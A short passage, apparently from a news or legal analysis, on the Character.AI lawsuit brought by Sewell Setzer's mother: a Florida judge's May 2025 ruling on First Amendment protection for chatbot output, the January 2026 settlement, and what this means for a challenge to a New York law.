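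The best-known case, which concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, ended without a verdict on that argument. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims proceed, and declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026. The judge's ruling decided only that the case could go on, but it makes the constitutional objection to New York's law less certain to succeed.
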